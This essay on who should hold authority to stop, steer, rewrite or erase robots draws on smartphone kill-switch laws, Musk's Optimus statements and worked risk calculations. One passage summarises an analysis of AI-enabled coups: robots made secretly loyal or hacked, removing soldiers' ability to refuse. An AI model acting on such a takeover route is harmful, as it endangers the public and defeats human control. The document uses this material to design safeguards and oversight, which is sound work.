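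Supporters of government access can reply that a robot swinging a knife, unlike a locked phone in an evidence room, must be stopped immediately, so someone must be able to stop it. Abelson and colleagues compare guaranteed access to data with a requirement that every aircraft be controllable from the ground, which might help against a hijacker but would create enormous risks. That comparison fits steering a robot better than stopping one, because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, while most robots can come to rest or lower themselves to the floor.

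The reply therefore supports a stop, but not a government key for steering or rewriting. It does not show that the police need a remote stop, since an officer can press the same button as anyone else, unless the robot is armed and nobody can approach it. In that case, a radio stop with a range of perhaps 50 metres would let officers halt the robot from behind cover, and anyone who stole a transmitter could not use it to freeze robots in another city. But whoever armed the robot might have removed the receiver, and the police would then have to use force.

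### What smartphone kill switches achieved

Smartphones offer a precedent for a switch that the law requires and the owner controls. A 2014 California law requires phones sold in the state after July 2015 to prompt the user to turn on a lock during set-up, according to the California Senate's (2014) analysis of the bill. The authorised user must be able to reverse the lock, which must survive a factory reset. Under the legal definitions reproduced in Legalfina's *Section § 22760*, the functions that the lock disables do not include 911 calls or emergency alerts.

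The digital rights group EFF (2014) objected that the bill did not make clear who could activate the switch, and that criminals or the police could exploit it. According to the California Assembly (2014), government requests to cut off a phone through the switch would fall under an existing law on interrupting communications. EFF acknowledged that limit but still opposed the bill. It also feared a legal requirement would lock in one kind of protection and keep out better ones.

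Apple introduced its lock in September 2013. Over the next 12 months, the number of stolen iPhones fell by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York, and smartphone theft in London halved, according to Fortune (2015). These figures are promising, but they are better evidence for the locks than for California's law, which had not yet taken effect. The prospect of the law may still have encouraged manufacturers to act.

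ABC7 News' *Smartphone theft down in San Francisco thanks to recent state law* (2017) credits the law with later falls of 22% from 2015 to 2016 and 50% since 2013. If robberies in 2013 are set at 100, these figures imply a level of 50 in 2016 and

50 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 64

in 2015. About 36 of the 50 points had therefore gone by 2015, when the law was in force for only half the year. None of these figures comes with a comparison city that had no locks, so other causes may explain part of the fall. Tom's Guide's *California Kill-Switch Law Based on Garbage Research* liked the law in theory but called the research behind it shoddy.

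Some thieves may have switched to other phones after Apple introduced its first lock. IBTimes UK's *Apple Kill Switch Makes Stolen iPhones Unsellable Worldwide* (2026) cites a report that London iPhone thefts fell by 24% within months, while thefts of Samsung phones rose by 3%. The rise is small, and the percentages alone do not show how many thieves switched.

Thieves also learned to exploit weaknesses in the locks. In LBC's *'You need to give up'*, London's police chief, Mark Rowley, says that about 80% of phones stolen in the city used to be reactivated abroad, and that the share fell to 20% or less after Apple strengthened its protection and turned it on by default. LBC's *Force tech giants to make stolen phones 'unusable bricks'* reports that security flaws had made most of the earlier reactivations possible. A kill switch can therefore exist for more than a decade without making most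 stolen devices worthless.

According to Telecompaper's *Mobile UK welcomes mobile phone theft crackdown in London* (2026), London had 71,867 phone thefts and robberies in 2025, down from 81,439 in 2024, and 39,793 in the first eight months of 2026, down from 49,136 in the same months of 2025. The yearly fall grew from about 12% to 19%. Better locks may have contributed, but police had also broken up at least ten groups that handled stolen phones. The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) reports more than 700 further arrests in one month.

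A robot's lock should likewise be on by default, survive a factory reset and leave the local stop, controlled descent and any other emergency functions working. Fortune (2014) pointed out that phone sellers need a safe way to transfer the switch to a buyer. Resale needs more care with robots, because a seller who kept control of one might be able to drive it around the buyer's home rather than just disable it.

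An owner's switch can also depend on the manufacturer. Owners mark an iPhone as lost through Apple's Find My system, so Apple relays the command. A robot's owner would depend less on the manufacturer if the robot accepted a stop command signed with the owner's key, whichever server delivered it.

### Robot armies and concentrated power

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, once promised to limit his company's control over its humanoid robot, Optimus. In a TED interview in April 2022, he said it would be important for the robot to have a chip "that cannot be updated over the air", so that anyone could halt it by saying "stop". Coconote's *Elon Musk's Optimistic Vision for Future Technologies* has the transcript, and Teslarati's *Elon Musk on Optimus humanoid robot production and price* quotes the remark. In 2023, he added that Tesla would not override a user's decision to switch Optimus off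 by remote control, phone or button, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla shares Optimus robot's AI progress*.

The assurance means only that Tesla would not restart a robot after its user had switched it off. It would not prevent Tesla from stopping, steering or rewriting a robot that is running. The chip would protect the stop from hostile updates, but recognising a spoken word in a noisy factory takes software, and nobody could fix a flaw in that software without replacing the chip. A button that cuts the motor current can fail in far fewer ways.

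On Tesla's earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Musk said he wanted more voting power in the company because he worried that someone could oust him after he had built an "enormous robot army". He said he wanted "not control, but a strong influence" over it. Investing.com published the transcript.

Musk was talking about shares, not passwords, so he did not directly contradict his earlier promise. But voting power determines who runs Tesla, and whoever runs Tesla decides who holds the signing keys and what goes into the next update. If Musk were ousted, as he fears, his successor would gain whatever power he had built into the fleet and would be bound by his promise only if the hardware enforced it.

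Tesla has not yet built Elon Musk's "robot army". Mint's *Inside Elon Musk's Optimus robot project* reported in January 2026 that workers built each Optimus by hand and that engineers often operated it remotely at public events. Musk's pay package includes a goal of selling at least one million robots within ten years, and BNN Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* (2026) reports that he still expects Tesla to build millions. According to HotNews.ro's *Armata de roboți a lui Elon Musk* (2026), he now expects Tesla to produce a very useful robot at scale in the last quarter of 2027.

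Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) analyses how a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. Anyone attempting a coup today needs the cooperation of soldiers, who can refuse. Autonomous military robots would remove this protection if they put a leader's orders above the law, if a developer had secretly made them loyal to one person, or if someone hacked them. A small group might also use AI to build a new force quickly and in secret. The group would not need to control the whole military, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

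The analysis concerns AI much more capable than the systems of early 2025 and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Household robots are slow and weak by comparison, though a large fleet could block streets or watch people. More immediately, a military should examine who can update its robots as carefully as it examines who can give them orders.

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. A simple calculation shows what several suppliers can and cannot do. Suppose that each supplier has an independent 2% chance per year that someone captures its robots. With one supplier, the chance of losing the whole fleet is 2%. With four equal suppliers, it is 0.02⁴, or about one in six million, but the chance of losing at least a quarter rises to

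1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%

Splitting the fleet among four suppliers makes a coup more likely if a quarter of the robots is enough to carry one out. The split helps only if the remaining forces can and will intervene, and it helps much less if all four suppliers use the same AI model.

### The case for a central stop

Spreading authority widely has a cost when a whole model line proves dangerous. Suppose that 50,000 robots of one model are in use and that a faulty gripper causes one serious injury per 100,000 robot-days, or 0.5 a day. The manufacturer discovers the fault but can only ask owners to switch their robots off, and 5% of the remaining owners do so each day. The expected number of further injuries is

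0.5 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10

A central stop that reached every robot within an hour would reduce this to about 0.02. That is a strong reason to let the manufacturer stop the whole fleet, but not to let it steer or rewrite the robots on its own, because the robots can stay stopped while others examine the repair.

A central stop can hurt people too. If 2,000 of the robots help people who cannot get out of bed alone, a sudden stop may leave some of those people stranded. Before stopping, the robots should finish any lift they can complete safely, and care services need staff who can take over.

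### Dividing authority by function

The commands to stop, steer and rewrite a robot need different rules because delay and abuse do different amounts of harm in each case. Suppose three parties hold authority over a robot. Each has a 30% chance of being unreachable in an emergency, and a 1% chance per year of abusing its power or losing its key to someone who abuses it. If these events are independent, the results are as follows.

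| Who must agree | Chance that nobody can act in time | Chance of abuse in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One party, with no others | 30% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 2.7% | 3% |
| All three | 66% | 0.0001% |

It makes sense to let any of them stop the robot, because a failure to stop can be fatal, while an unnecessary stop usually does less harm, as the off-switch calculation also suggested. Rewriting can usually wait and can do lasting damage, so it makes sense to require several approvals, as in threshold signing. The division below applies this reasoning to all four forms of override.

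| Command | Who may give it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The person beside the robot, the owner, the operator, the manufacturer or the police | The command cannot steer or restart the robot, and the robot records who sent it |
| Steer | Someone whom the owner has let in | Consent expires after a set time, and a light or sound warns people nearby |
| Rewrite | The manufacturer, with a trustee or regulator and the owner | The manufacturer publishes a notice before installation |
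| Erase | The owner, or the manufacturer with the owner's agreement | The robot makes an encrypted backup first, and the owner can refuse |

Yarbo has promised to ask for the user's authorisation before diagnostic access, which nearly meets the steering rule. To meet it fully, the login would also have to lack root access, because a technician who had it could install a permanent backdoor during half an hour of permitted steering.

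A right to refuse means little if the owner loses service by using it. When Yarbo asked owners to connect their mowers for a security update, it said staying offline in the meantime would not affect the warranty. Similar protection should cover owners who refuse to let a manufacturer erase a robot's memory. But owners should not be able to block every deletion, because a patient may have a good reason to want private data removed from a hospital's robot.

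The manufacturer must not be able to change these rules on its own. The stop and the steering timer therefore need separate hardware, and the startup program has to check all the required signatures before it runs new software.

#### A fault across the whole fleet

In the case of the faulty gripper, the manufacturer can stop every robot immediately. If the latest update caused the fault, the robots can return to the previous version without a new review, provided the approvers agreed to this in advance. If every version has the fault, the robots must stay stopped until it is repaired, which may take days.

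Dividing authority among several approvers works less well if criminals are already exploiting a security flaw. An emergency rule could let the manufacturer and one other approver install a temporary repair that expires after a week unless the remaining approvers confirm it. Manufacturers would be tempted to call ordinary updates emergencies, so someone would have to review each use of the rule afterward.

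Deciding who may restart a stopped robot is harder. If anyone on site can restart it, an impatient warehouse manager may put a dangerous gripper back among the workers. If nobody on site can, the manufacturer can disable any robot for good by announcing a fault. A regulator could resolve this by confirming or lifting the stop within three days, with no restart allowed until it decides. Three days is still a long time for someone who depends on the robot, especially if the alarm was false.

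#### A stolen robot

The owner can stop a stolen robot remotely, but the thief can restart it by hand. The robot therefore needs a separate theft lock that only the owner's code can release. Steering the robot home would be unwise because it could hit a child or an innocent buyer. Sending its location to the police is safer. The owner should also be able to erase the robot's records of private conversations and floor plans, without a backup if the connection is too slow to make one.

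These rules work only if the right person is recorded as the robot's owner. A dishonest seller may take the buyer's money and then report the robot stolen. To prevent this, both parties could confirm the transfer at the robot, which would then cancel the old owner's keys. A divorcing couple may also both claim the robot, and a court would have to settle that dispute because no technical rule can.

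#### A government order to disable robots abroad

Suppose country A orders a manufacturer to disable 20,000 robots in country B's hospitals. If the manufacturer tries to do this by installing hostile software, approvers in B can refuse to sign the software. But the division of authority lets the manufacturer send a stop command on its own, so it offers little protection against an order to stop the robots. If each robot takes a technician ten minutes to restart, a hospital with 60 robots and two technicians would need five hours to restart them all, and the manufacturer could then stop them again.

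One remedy is to require approval from an authority in B before the manufacturer can stop more than 100 robots at once. A robot cannot detect how many others have received the same command, so the commands would have to pass through a relay in B that counts them. The relay would have to count over time, or the manufacturer could stop the robots in batches of 99. In the gripper example, waiting two hours for approval would add about 0.04 expected injuries, a small risk to accept for protection against a foreign government. The same delay could be disastrous during a hijacking that spreads by the minute.

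The relay would not help robots that depend on the manufacturer's cloud, because the manufacturer could disable them by switching off the server. Only an offline mode or a server in B would keep them running.

The order may also be justified. If B's army had bought the robots legally and was using them to invade a neighbour, A would have good reason to want them stopped, and B's power to refuse would protect the invader.
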